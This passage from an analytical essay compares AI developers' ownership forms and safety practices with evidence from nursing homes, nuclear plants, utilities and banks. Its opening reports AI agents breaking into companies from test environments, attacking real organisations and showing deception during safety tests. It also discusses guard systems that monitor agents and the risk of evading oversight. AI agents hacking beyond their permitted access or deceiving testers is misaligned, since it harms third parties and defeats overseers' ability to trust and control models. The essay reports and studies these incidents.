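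Other developers soon had similar cases. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, write that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents and explained that a configuration error had connected its models to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

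Models from Anthropic and OpenAI also misbehaved when the British institute tested them. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they attacked "real people and organizations". *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) treats the case as a sign of a growing problem of control.

Two of the four developers whose own tests led to break-ins have guardians, and the other two belong to larger companies. These four also have the highest scores in the safety index. They have some of the most capable models, probably test them more, and may be more willing to admit what went wrong, so this overlap does not show that good safety practices cause break-ins. A fair comparison would need the number of such tests each company ran, which nobody has published. Without those numbers, the absence of reported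 break-ins at Mistral or DeepSeek is not evidence that they are safer.

The incidents reveal a gap in guardians' powers. The OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release is little help when a model causes harm before anyone proposes to release it. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's outside testers finished only after broad use inside the company. To prevent such accidents, a guardian would have to oversee experiments and security as well as releases.

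### Form, country, size and leadership

A company's form seems to matter most for its written rules on safety oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine companies to have published a whistleblower policy, and their frameworks have two of the three highest governance scores. Companies' conduct does not match their rules very closely. The index's reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud fell short of their own policies in how they treated whistleblowers. They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisers.

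Having a parent company may matter too. The reviewers contrasted what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says about the dangers of AI with how Google responds to proposed regulation. The head of a unit can hold sincere views without setting the parent's policy. But the reviewers found OpenAI hostile to safety regulation too, and only Anthropic generally supportive, so having a guardian does not ensure that a company will welcome regulation.

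All five American-owned companies in the index have published a framework, and none of the others has. The five include xAI, which has no guardian and a failing grade. Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu) and Mistral promised to publish frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024 but have not done so. Law partly explains the difference, because California now requires large developers to publish a framework, while China relies more on official rules and standards. Country matters much less for openness in general, since American companies scored only slightly higher than others in the transparency index.

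The evidence on size is mixed. Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia average 19 per cent for their frameworks, about twice as much as the start-ups Cohere and Magic, perhaps because a good framework takes specialist staff to write. Yet Writer and AI21 Labs are far more open than any of the large companies. A lack of money also cannot explain why Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, scores half as much as Anthropic on the safety index.

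Leadership is harder to measure than institutional form, but it matches how developers behave in several cases where form does not. The reviewers noticed that Meta began to treat the risks of advanced AI more seriously after it reshuffled its leaders, though its ownership had not changed. Mistral came last, and its leaders consistently play down the danger. If leaders matter this much, the main value of a guardian may be to keep a company careful after its founders leave. Nobody can test that yet, because co-founders still run both OpenAI and Anthropic.

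## What do state-backed and public-interest developers add?

Founders and investors make most of the decisions at the developers that lead the safety index. State-backed developers answer partly to the officials who award them contracts and permits, and public-interest labs answer partly to donors and research councils. They may therefore take precautions that a company in need of revenue would skip, or study questions that no customer will pay for. But most of them are well behind the frontier, so they can make the most capable systems safer only by influencing the companies that build them.

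### What governments give and what they ask for

Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded as Zhipu in 2019, got much of its early support from Chinese cities. *Chinese AI firm Zhipu raises $257 million in state-backed funding spree* (Mo and Goh) describes three investments in March 2025: 300 million yuan from Chengdu's high-tech zone, 500 million yuan from a company owned by the city of Zhuhai, and a 1 billion yuan round that included a Hangzhou fund. As part of the Chengdu deal, Z.ai agreed to develop a model for Sichuan province and build a training centre and a research facility in the city. Shanghai's state funds added $140 million that summer, according to Caixin Global (2025). The Edge Singapore reports that backing from local governments and large technology companies helped Z.ai win state-linked contracts. The reported terms of these investments concern local industry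 rather than safety.

Even if cities had supplied all 1.8 billion yuan of the March investments, the money would have covered less than seven months of Z.ai's research and development. The company spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was 191 million, according to Caixin Global (2026). Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds* (Dina, 2026) reports a further fundraising that September, about twenty times the March total. Officials now influence Z.ai mainly through contracts, permits and rules, and they do not always help it. The company had first hoped to list in Shanghai, but turned to Hong Kong after China's securities regulator gave it no feedback.

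The French state supports Mistral as a shareholder, through Bpifrance, and as a customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the military and several public agencies access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. France seems to want, most of all, a supplier that no foreign government can cut off. Mistral has published no safety framework, although it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code requires developers of the riskiest models to write a framework and show it to the EU's AI Office, but not to publish all of it. Mistral may therefore have disclosed more to regulators than to the public.

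G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has close ties to its government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and a sovereign wealth fund owns part of it. G42 has published a safety framework, as has South Korea's Naver. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers both. Some of the pressure on G42 came from abroad, because it needed American chips. American officials had urged it to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. That investment came with a binding agreement on security and responsible use, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. A foreign supplier may therefore have done as much as G42's own government to make it document its precautions.

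### When the promoter is also the regulator

A government that promotes a company has a reason to regulate it gently, though its financial interest in doing so can be small. At Z.ai's July 2024 valuation, Chengdu's investment would have bought about 1.5 per cent of the company. A rule that cut Z.ai's value by a tenth would then have cost the city 30 million yuan, or about 4 million dollars.

Prestige is probably a stronger motive. The Beijing city government's website carried Beijing Daily's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), which celebrated Z.ai's listing as proof that the city was "at the forefront" of a global race. An official who held back Z.ai's next model would be slowing a company that colleagues were promoting.

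In France, the conflict between regulating AI companies and protecting a national champion was public. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral had lobbied against binding rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. The EU adopted binding rules anyway. A government has less power to protect its champion when it regulates jointly with 26 other governments.

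State backing could plausibly improve safety too. A government can order a delay and bear the cost, whereas a private developer's investors can sell their shares if they lose patience. The government also represents, at least in principle, people who would suffer from a catastrophe but have nothing a developer needs. If officials control the developer's contracts and permits, those people gain some influence over whether it survives.

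China is the best place to test this, because its officials can stop a release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Chinese officials did not consider models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 an unacceptable risk. Z.ai released that model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power could run and alter it. Webster thinks officials value the influence and business that open models bring. They may also expect American companies, whose models are about six months ahead, to run into new dangers first. Chinese officials could then learn from those problems and block the next Chinese release.

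That plan depends on how much warning there is. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 about level overall with an OpenAI model released six months earlier. In hacking, the model was level with an Anthropic model released four months earlier. American companies would have to discover and disclose a danger within that time, and Chinese officials would have to act on it before developers published the weights.

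Chinese officials have considered tighter rules. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, cites analysts who thought in July that such rules might be imminent. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. By contrast, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued in an internal July memo that security comes from broad participation and oversight, not from technological barriers, according to Popa's *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (2026).

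The export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed in October were fairly mild. They covered 23 AI technologies, and the ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But they exempted access through websites and apps, as well as technology that was already public, and the ministry promised simpler licences for open-source exports. Within nine days, state media were saying that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Export controls are an odd tool for safety anyway, because they do nothing about misuse or accidents inside China.

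The clearest example of caution at Z.ai was officially the company's own decision, in August 2026, to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access during the delay, and that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over the model after release. Officials may have influenced the decision, given their talks with the company in July. The delay doesn't seem to have bothered investors, who gave Z.ai $5 billion the following month, but it was short. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, warn that government support for open models may not last, so Z.ai also has a commercial reason to look responsible.

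### The open-weight framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published joint guidance for developers of capable open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot monitor their use of the model, withdraw it or make them install a fix.

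Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will run a model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile retraining and how well society could cope. A release is too dangerous when the exposure it creates exceeds what society can absorb. Developers then place the model in one of three zones: green for full release, yellow for staged or restricted access, and red for suspending the release. Tse and colleagues offer no scale for combining these judgements, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

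Their most useful advice is to assess an open model by the most dangerous version someone could make from it. They cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. A capability that is tolerable in a closed model protected by filters and account bans may therefore be intolerable in an open one.

However, the framework only makes recommendations and does not bind anyone, including Z.ai. It sets no numerical limits or deadlines and names nobody at Z.ai who could stop a release. Tse and colleagues praise the staged release of GLM-5.3 but do not say which zone the model belonged in. The document falls well short of the full framework that the Future of Life Institute had urged Z.ai to publish. The institute's reviewers had described the company's habit of deferring to government guidance as "complete passivity". Still,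 critics can quote the new document, and because three Z.ai employees contributed to it, the company would find it awkward to release a powerful model without testing what hostile retraining could do to it.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they identify because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, although the warning thresholds they borrow from an earlier framework do cover it. Their own argument about recall suggests that open release does make it worse. If a closed model turned out to evade human oversight, its developer could switch it off, but copies of an open model would keep running wherever people had installed them.

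Concordia has also begun to test models. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but, according to Concordia, did not review, revise or veto it. That is progress for a company with a failing grade on the safety index. But Concordia relies on Chinese developers for work and cooperation, and it isn't a neutral judge of Z.ai. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that in August a Concordia researcher welcomed the GLM-5.3 delay as a first for a Chinese lab. Three months later, Concordia and Z.ai published their framework together.

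### Labs without investors

National champions such as Z.ai and Mistral publish weights but generally not their training data. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that weights alone do not let outsiders reproduce a model's training. Public-interest labs can publish everything, which may be their most distinctive contribution.

Apertus, the Swiss model, came with its training code, the method for preparing its data and copies of the model saved during training. Its developers used only public data and excluded material from websites that had opted out of AI training, even if they had collected it before the opt-out. Switzerland's federal universities funded the work, providing about 20 million francs for the wider research programme, and the national supercomputing centre supplied the computing power.

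The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably passed that threshold in 2023, while Apertus was still below it when it was released in September 2025.

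The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit started in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, is even more open. It releases its Olmo language models with their full training data and a tool that finds passages in the data matching what a model has written. If Olmo describes how to deceive a tester, a researcher can search the data for the source, remove the suspect documents and train the model again. A researcher studying a closed model can only guess whether it learned this from a story, a research paper or its later training. The larger version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, so this experiment costs far less than it would with a leading commercial model.

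The institute received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia in 2025. That is a large grant for academic research, but it would pay for less than four days of the computing capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

LawZero uses its independence to pursue a different AI design. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the nonprofit in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Safe Superintelligence, which also avoids selling products, has raised more than 250 times as much. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate its own uncertainty.

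An AI system without goals could act as a guard on ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. Even an accurate guard would need a very low limit. If it let through 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5 per cent. Nobody knows yet whether a system without goals can be capable enough to judge a very capable agent. An ordinary company has little incentive to find out, because customers mostly want AI that does things for them.

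### Should there be a public option?

Some scholars want governments to build AI that competes with commercial models. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), argue that a state should not depend on a handful of companies for systems it needs for its security. A public developer would also employ people who could tell whether a contractor's claims were true. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024), stress accountability and want the public to have a say in decisions that companies now make privately, such as which data to train on and who gets access when computing power is scarce.

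Both arguments concern power and accountability more than accidents, but they have some bearing on safety. A public developer would have no shareholders pressing for an early release. It could test methods that reduce revenue and publish the results whether or not the methods worked.

The cost is a serious objection. A public developer that kept up with the frontier would need tens of billions of dollars, and legislators would have to keep paying even in years when it had little to show for the money. A much smaller budget would produce something like Apertus, which is useful for research and public services but tells us little about the most dangerous systems. (Proposals for a single international project try to solve this by pooling money, though they would also mean fewer independent developers.)

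Political control is harder to fix with money. The government would both own and regulate a public developer, so the conflict of interest would be sharper than with national champions. A new government could cut the developer's safety research, turn it towards surveillance or make its models repeat official views. Webster notes that Chinese models already have some political discipline built into their weights. Running a public developer through universities, as Switzerland did, gives researchers some protection, and so would an endowment that politicians could not take back. However, politicians are more likely to interfere when more money is involved.

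Advocates of public AI usually want open weights as well, which creates a problem if a public project succeeds. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents concentrated power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Anthropic's warning rests largely on the fact that anyone can download and modify GLM-5.3. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but Z.ai had conceded the basic point in August.

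Open models have also helped defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. This is perhaps the best example so far of variety among developers helping in an emergency. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a sceptical reply from Papadatos of SaferAI that criminals can change tactics in a week but hospitals cannot.

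A public developer can make some models more open than others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on how safe a model has proved to be. A public lab could release its small models in full and let only vetted researchers work with the weights of a more capable one. This lab would be less open than Apertus or Olmo, and it would grow more like the companies it was meant to differ from as it got closer to the frontier.

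### Influence from behind the frontier

A developer that is years behind can still change what the leaders do, and research is the most promising way. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which documents about biological threats had been removed. They then tried to teach these filtered models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, but they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

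Only researchers who control the training data can run this experiment, but they don't need a frontier model. Fifteen months later, Tse and colleagues recommended such data filtering as one of the most durable defences for open models. Anthropic's researchers published similar work in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, so the idea might have spread without a nonprofit's help. Z.ai has also recommended filtering but has not promised to do it.

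Writing standards is a weaker reason to fund a public developer, because organisations that train no frontier models can also do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates other developers' models, helped to establish frontier safety frameworks. Ideas also spread when people move between institutions. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, founded the nonprofit research centre from which METR emerged, worked for the American government and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. None of this required a public lab with its own large model, though such a lab would give more researchers practical experience without giving them stock options in a company.

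Comparison works for some questions. Since Apertus honours opt-out requests, a company that calls this impossible has to explain why. The company may reply that larger models need more data, and a small lab cannot easily prove it wrong. The same difficulty affects research on deception and loss of control, because a model two years behind may not show the behaviour that worries people in the newest ones. There, a government with 150 million dollars to spend would probably learn more by paying independent researchers to study the leading companies' models from the inside, if it could make the companies give them access.

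## What do other industries show about ownership, variety and safety?

AI developers are too few, and serious accidents too rare, to compare safety records by institutional form. Nursing homes, power stations and water utilities number in the thousands, and things go wrong at them often enough to measure. Researchers have mostly used them to study whether one form of ownership is safer than another. This is a different question from whether a mixture of forms is safer than a single form, and the two answers can conflict. If nonprofit nursing homes were always safer than for-profit ones and nothing else mattered, the safest population would contain no for-profit homes, and its Blau index would be zero.

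### Nursing homes

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. The other 39 had less consistent results.

The average differences were modest. Nonprofit homes scored about 11 per cent higher on the number or quality of their staff, and their residents had 9 per cent lower odds of a pressure ulcer, a wound caused by lying too long in one position. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer faults in government inspections, but chance could explain those two gaps. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* cites an estimate that Americans would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every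 home.

Research from other countries is mixed. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* found that people in for-profit homes in Australian cities had a 13 per cent higher risk of death than those in nonprofit homes, but were no more likely to go to hospital unexpectedly. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes in Sweden. Public bodies own most of the buildings there, even where private companies provide the care, which may limit how much the companies can differ.

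Frailer people may also end up in for-profit homes, which would make those homes look worse than they are. Comparing the same home before and after a change of owner is a better test. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when private equity firms bought American nursing homes. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes, 1,674 of which private equity firms bought in 128 deals.

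A comparison with other for-profit nursing homes suggested that deaths during a stay or within 90 days of it rose by about 2 per cent after private equity firms bought a home. But the purchased homes had begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on people's tendency to choose a home nearby, and compared patients who lived closer to a home owned by private equity with similar patients who lived closer to another home. They estimated that private equity ownership raised deaths by 11 per cent, or about two extra deaths for every 100 patients, which would mean roughly 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. The 11 per cent estimate strictly applies to patients who chose a home because it was close, although a further analysis gave a similar average for all the patients.

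After private equity firms bought nursing homes, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The private equity firm Carlyle bought one chain, HCR ManorCare, for about $6.3 billion in 2007 and sold its buildings four years later for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to rent the homes it had owned, and it went bankrupt in 2018.

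All the homes in this comparison were for-profit, so the category "for-profit" hides differences that affect safety. The same is probably true of AI developers. Safe Superintelligence and a start-up that has to repay large loans next year may have similar charters but face very different pressures.

Gupta and colleagues cite research that found better products and safer workplaces after private equity firms bought companies in other industries. They suspect that nursing homes differ because patients and families find it hard to judge care, and because the government pays a fixed daily rate regardless of quality. Buyers of AI are better at judging some things, such as whether a program works, but they can't easily tell whether a model is hiding its aims from its testers. The comparison fails in one respect, because neglect in one nursing home harms that home's residents, while the worst AI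 accidents would mostly harm people who had never chosen the developer.

### Nuclear reactors under new owners

Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold or transferred about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at these reactors, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

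These figures come from an earlier version of the research, a chapter of Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*. It covers 103 reactors and compares the change at those that moved to new owners with the change over the same period at the rest. Unplanned power changes, which usually mean that something has malfunctioned, fell by 17 per cent, fires by 46 per cent and serious enforcement actions by 35 per cent. These estimates were imprecise. The reactors were also producing more electricity, which gave them more chances to go wrong. For a given output, unplanned power changes fell by 28 per cent and enforcement actions by 42 per cent, and neither fall was likely to be due to chance.

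Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller and less certain improvement. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect on unplanned power changes was no longer significant. Hausman published a reply, but it seems safest to conclude that the sales did not make these reactors noticeably more dangerous.

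Hausman's explanation is that safety problems can shut a reactor down, which reduces its owner's profits. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run. Hausman puts the running cost at about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.1 cents for plants that burn fossil fuels. If fossil-fuel plants set the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 in operating profit for each day it is idle. A utility with regulated prices could often pass that loss on to its customers, but the new owners could not.

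The threat of paying for a disaster had much less to do with it, because American law caps what owners owe. In 2010 a plant's own insurance covered $375 million, and after an accident owners would have paid up to about $112 million more for each of the country's 104 reactors. That comes to about $12 billion in total, and the federal government was responsible for the rest.

Hausman adds that the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut down a plant, and that it might not hold at a plant about to close, where the owner has little future profit to protect. Meltdown risk also can't be observed directly. Because the reactors changed owners and pricing rules at about the same time, the research can't show which change mattered.

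An AI developer has similar reasons to prevent faults that interrupt its service, but less commercial reason to worry about dangers that don't, such as a slow leak of its most capable model to a foreign government. Hausman makes the same point about nuclear plants, where storing spent fuel and guarding the site have less to do with selling electricity. Those are the precautions a profit-seeking owner is most likely to neglect unless a regulator checks them.

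### Public bodies under environmental law

Government ownership removes the pressure for profit, which might make it safer. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) tested this in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, using American environmental records. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for differences such as facility size and local poverty.

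Public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones. In a typical year about 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were violating the Clean Air Act, and 5 per cent were serious violators. Public ownership raised each figure by about one percentage point, or 9 per cent for violators and 20 per cent for serious violators. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more violations of health standards than private ones and 29 per cent more failures to test or report properly. However, when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant.

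Regulators also seemed more lenient towards public facilities. They were about 20 per cent less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules. *Environmental Regulation*, a summary for policymakers (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015), also reports that public violators were 1 per cent less likely to receive any penalty under the Clean Air Act and, among water utilities, 3 per cent less likely to face formal action. Chance could easily explain both of these smaller gaps.

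Their explanation is political. A private company can often raise its prices to pay for a new filter, but a public manager may need elected officials to approve the spending. Fining a city's water utility takes money from the same people the regulator is meant to protect, and closing it would leave them without water. Public bodies can also appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over its attempt to build a dam in breach of environmental law, then got an exemption from Congress.

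This finding is a reason to doubt that a government AI developer would be careful just because it has no shareholders. A regulator could find it very hard to shut down a government's own AI project, particularly one the armed forces relied on. But Konisky and Teodoro compared public facilities with private ones, and many of the private hospitals were probably nonprofits, so the results are little evidence of how safe a nonprofit developer would be. Konisky also warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can bring its own problems (Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015)).

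### Why the safer form changes from one industry to another

The search for profit seems to have harmed patients in nursing homes but done no damage, or some good, at nuclear reactors. Part of the reason is that poor quality is easier to see at a reactor. Inspectors can count unplanned shutdowns because the electricity grid records the reactor's output, whereas rushed nursing care may leave no trace. A shutdown also costs the reactor's owner money immediately, while a nursing home that employs fewer assistants saves money and may keep its patients. The regulator's power over the owner matters too, since a regulator could close an unsafe private reactor but could hardly close a city's water supply.

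This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and three reasons can fit almost any pattern in so few comparisons. It can still be tested. If it is right, commercial AI developers should do well at preventing faults that customers notice, such as agents that delete files, whatever their institutional form. Form should matter more for dangers that customers never see, especially where no regulator can halt a model's use. Developers with mission guardians have higher safety scores overall, but nobody has tested whether their lead is largest on hidden dangers.

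### When a mixture is safer than a single form

None of these results shows that a mixed population is safer, but it could be if one form makes another safer. In 2003 the health economists David Grabowski and Richard Hirth found that for-profit nursing homes in America provided better care where nonprofits had a larger share of the market. They argued that nonprofits attracted people who couldn't judge quality for themselves, so for-profit homes had to provide better care to attract the rest. But if care keeps improving as the nonprofit share rises, the best share might be 100 per cent, and the finding would then support nonprofits rather than a mixture.

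A mixture can also make it less likely that every organisation fails at once. Suppose that ten organisations share a hidden weakness, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that makes all ten fail. If five of them instead had a different weakness, with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing failure, the risk of losing all ten in the same year would drop from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. But the chance of at least five failing would nearly double, from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent, and the average number of failures per year would stay the same.

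Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. A country can cope with losing half its power stations more easily than losing all of them. If a failure at any one AI developer could cause a catastrophe, the mixture makes things worse. It helps only where society needs some developers to remain trustworthy after others have failed, for instance to help repair the damage.

### Reactor designs in France and the United States

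France and the United States made nearly opposite choices about standardizing nuclear plants. Grubler reports in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* that France built 58 reactors of one basic type from the early 1970s, and that by 2000 they were producing almost 80 per cent of its electricity. American utilities could choose among four reactor makers, and about a dozen engineering firms each designed the rest of the plant in their own way. That allowed up to 48 combinations, not counting changes requested by utilities.

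Variety in the American nuclear industry was expensive. Lester (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, concluded that American plants ran noticeably less well because the country had several types of reactor and because many small utilities owned too few reactors to build them in groups. Experience also seems to transfer mainly between similar reactors, as *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs* argues in a comparison of the United States and France. But standardisation did not stop costs from rising in France, where the cost of reactors per unit of capacity more than tripled between the first generation and the last.

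In 1996 the economists Paul David and Geoffrey Rothwell analysed whether a country should build one reactor design or several. A country that repeats one design gets better at building and running it, but learns nothing about the designs it did not try. Suppose it wants 20 reactors and has two untested designs, one of which will turn out to cost 30 per cent more. The cheaper design costs 100 units per reactor for the first two and 90 after that, as builders gain experience. If the country picks one design at random for all 20, it pays 1,820 units for the cheaper design or 2,366 for the other, an average of 2,093. If it builds two of each and then 16 more of the cheaper design, it pays 1,900. But if the designs differ in cost by only 2 per cent, picking one at random is slightly cheaper on average.

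Variety helps in this example because it is temporary. It requires the country to learn from two reactors which design is better and then abandon the other. Real reactors take years to build and decades to reveal some of their faults. AI developers can compare many safety tests within weeks, which makes variety more useful to them. But no central planner can make competing companies drop a worse method once a better one is known.

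Variety can arise from financing as well as from a wish to experiment. *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* describes how China ended up with reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers, partly because of the financing it could get. Similarly, most of the differences between AI developers come from who was willing to fund them, and nobody chose the mix in order to learn from it.

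France's standardisation also depended on other countries' experiments, because France based its standard reactors on a proven American design. DeLeon's *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies* (1976) compared six countries and found that the most successful had typically developed several types of reactor. A country that standardises too soon may never learn whether another design was better. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) similarly warns the United States that building many copies of a practical design could block better ones.

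The danger of shared faults became clear in late 2021, when the French power company EDF found cracks in safety pipes at one of its newest reactors. It then found cracks at others and shut a number of reactors for checks and repairs. Partly as a result, French nuclear output fell from about 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, during a European energy crisis. Nobody was hurt, and uniformity also helped, because once EDF had found a crack in one reactor, it knew where to look in the others. With 58 different designs, EDF would have been less likely to lose so many reactors at once but might have taken much longer to find each fault.

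Most of this evidence concerns costs and reliability, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare to compare the two countries on safety. It is also about variety of reactor design. France had one state-controlled operator and one basic design, so its record cannot show what would have happened if several kinds of owner had run identical reactors. In AI, the closest parallel to variety of reactor design is variety in safety practices and models.

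### Banks

Banking has had a real mixture of owners for more than a century, including shareholders, governments and, at cooperative banks, the customers. Researchers often measure a bank's stability with the z-score:

z = (capital + average return) ÷ standard deviation of returns

Capital and returns are percentages of the bank's assets. The score is how many standard deviations returns would have to fall below their average to use up the bank's capital. A commercial bank with 8 per cent capital, a 1 per cent return and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a score of 6. A cooperative with 7 per cent capital, a 0.5 per cent return and a standard deviation of 0.75 has a score of 10, so it is safer despite having less capital and lower profits.

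In 2007 Heiko Hesse and Martin Čihák, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found much the same pattern in real banks from richer countries. Cooperative banks were more stable than commercial ones because their returns varied less. The economists suggested that cooperatives give customers good terms in normal years and take back some of that benefit in bad ones. But they also found that weak commercial banks were less stable where cooperatives were common, perhaps because those banks had lost ordinary customers and turned to riskier business.

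Something similar could happen in AI. If a well-funded nonprofit gave away good models, weaker companies might lose revenue and test less in response. A safer developer's effect on total risk therefore depends on which customers it takes and from whom, and its own safety record does not measure that effect.

Different owners do not guarantee different behaviour either. SachsenLB, a public-sector bank in eastern Germany, needed a rescue in 2007 after investing heavily in American mortgage securities, the same kind of asset that ruined private banks. A mixture of owners is also more attractive in banking than in AI development, because governments can usually contain the failure of one bank, and their greatest fear is that many will fail together.

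### A second weapons laboratory

The United States had one laboratory for designing nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, until the government opened another at Livermore, California, in September 1952. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had pushed for it because Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow in developing the hydrogen bomb. The government's main scientific advisers on atomic energy opposed the plan. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's own first two tests, in 1953, largely failed, but Livermore later became a serious competitor and designed the first warhead for the Polaris submarine missile.

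Safety benefited most from having two groups of experts who could check each other's work. This became more important after the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, because neither laboratory could explode a weapon to settle a doubt about it. Each laboratory now reviews the other's assessments of its warheads. In 2015 a committee of the US National Academies judged this peer review broadly sound, but worried that real competition in design had faded. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot count the faults that one laboratory found and the other had missed.

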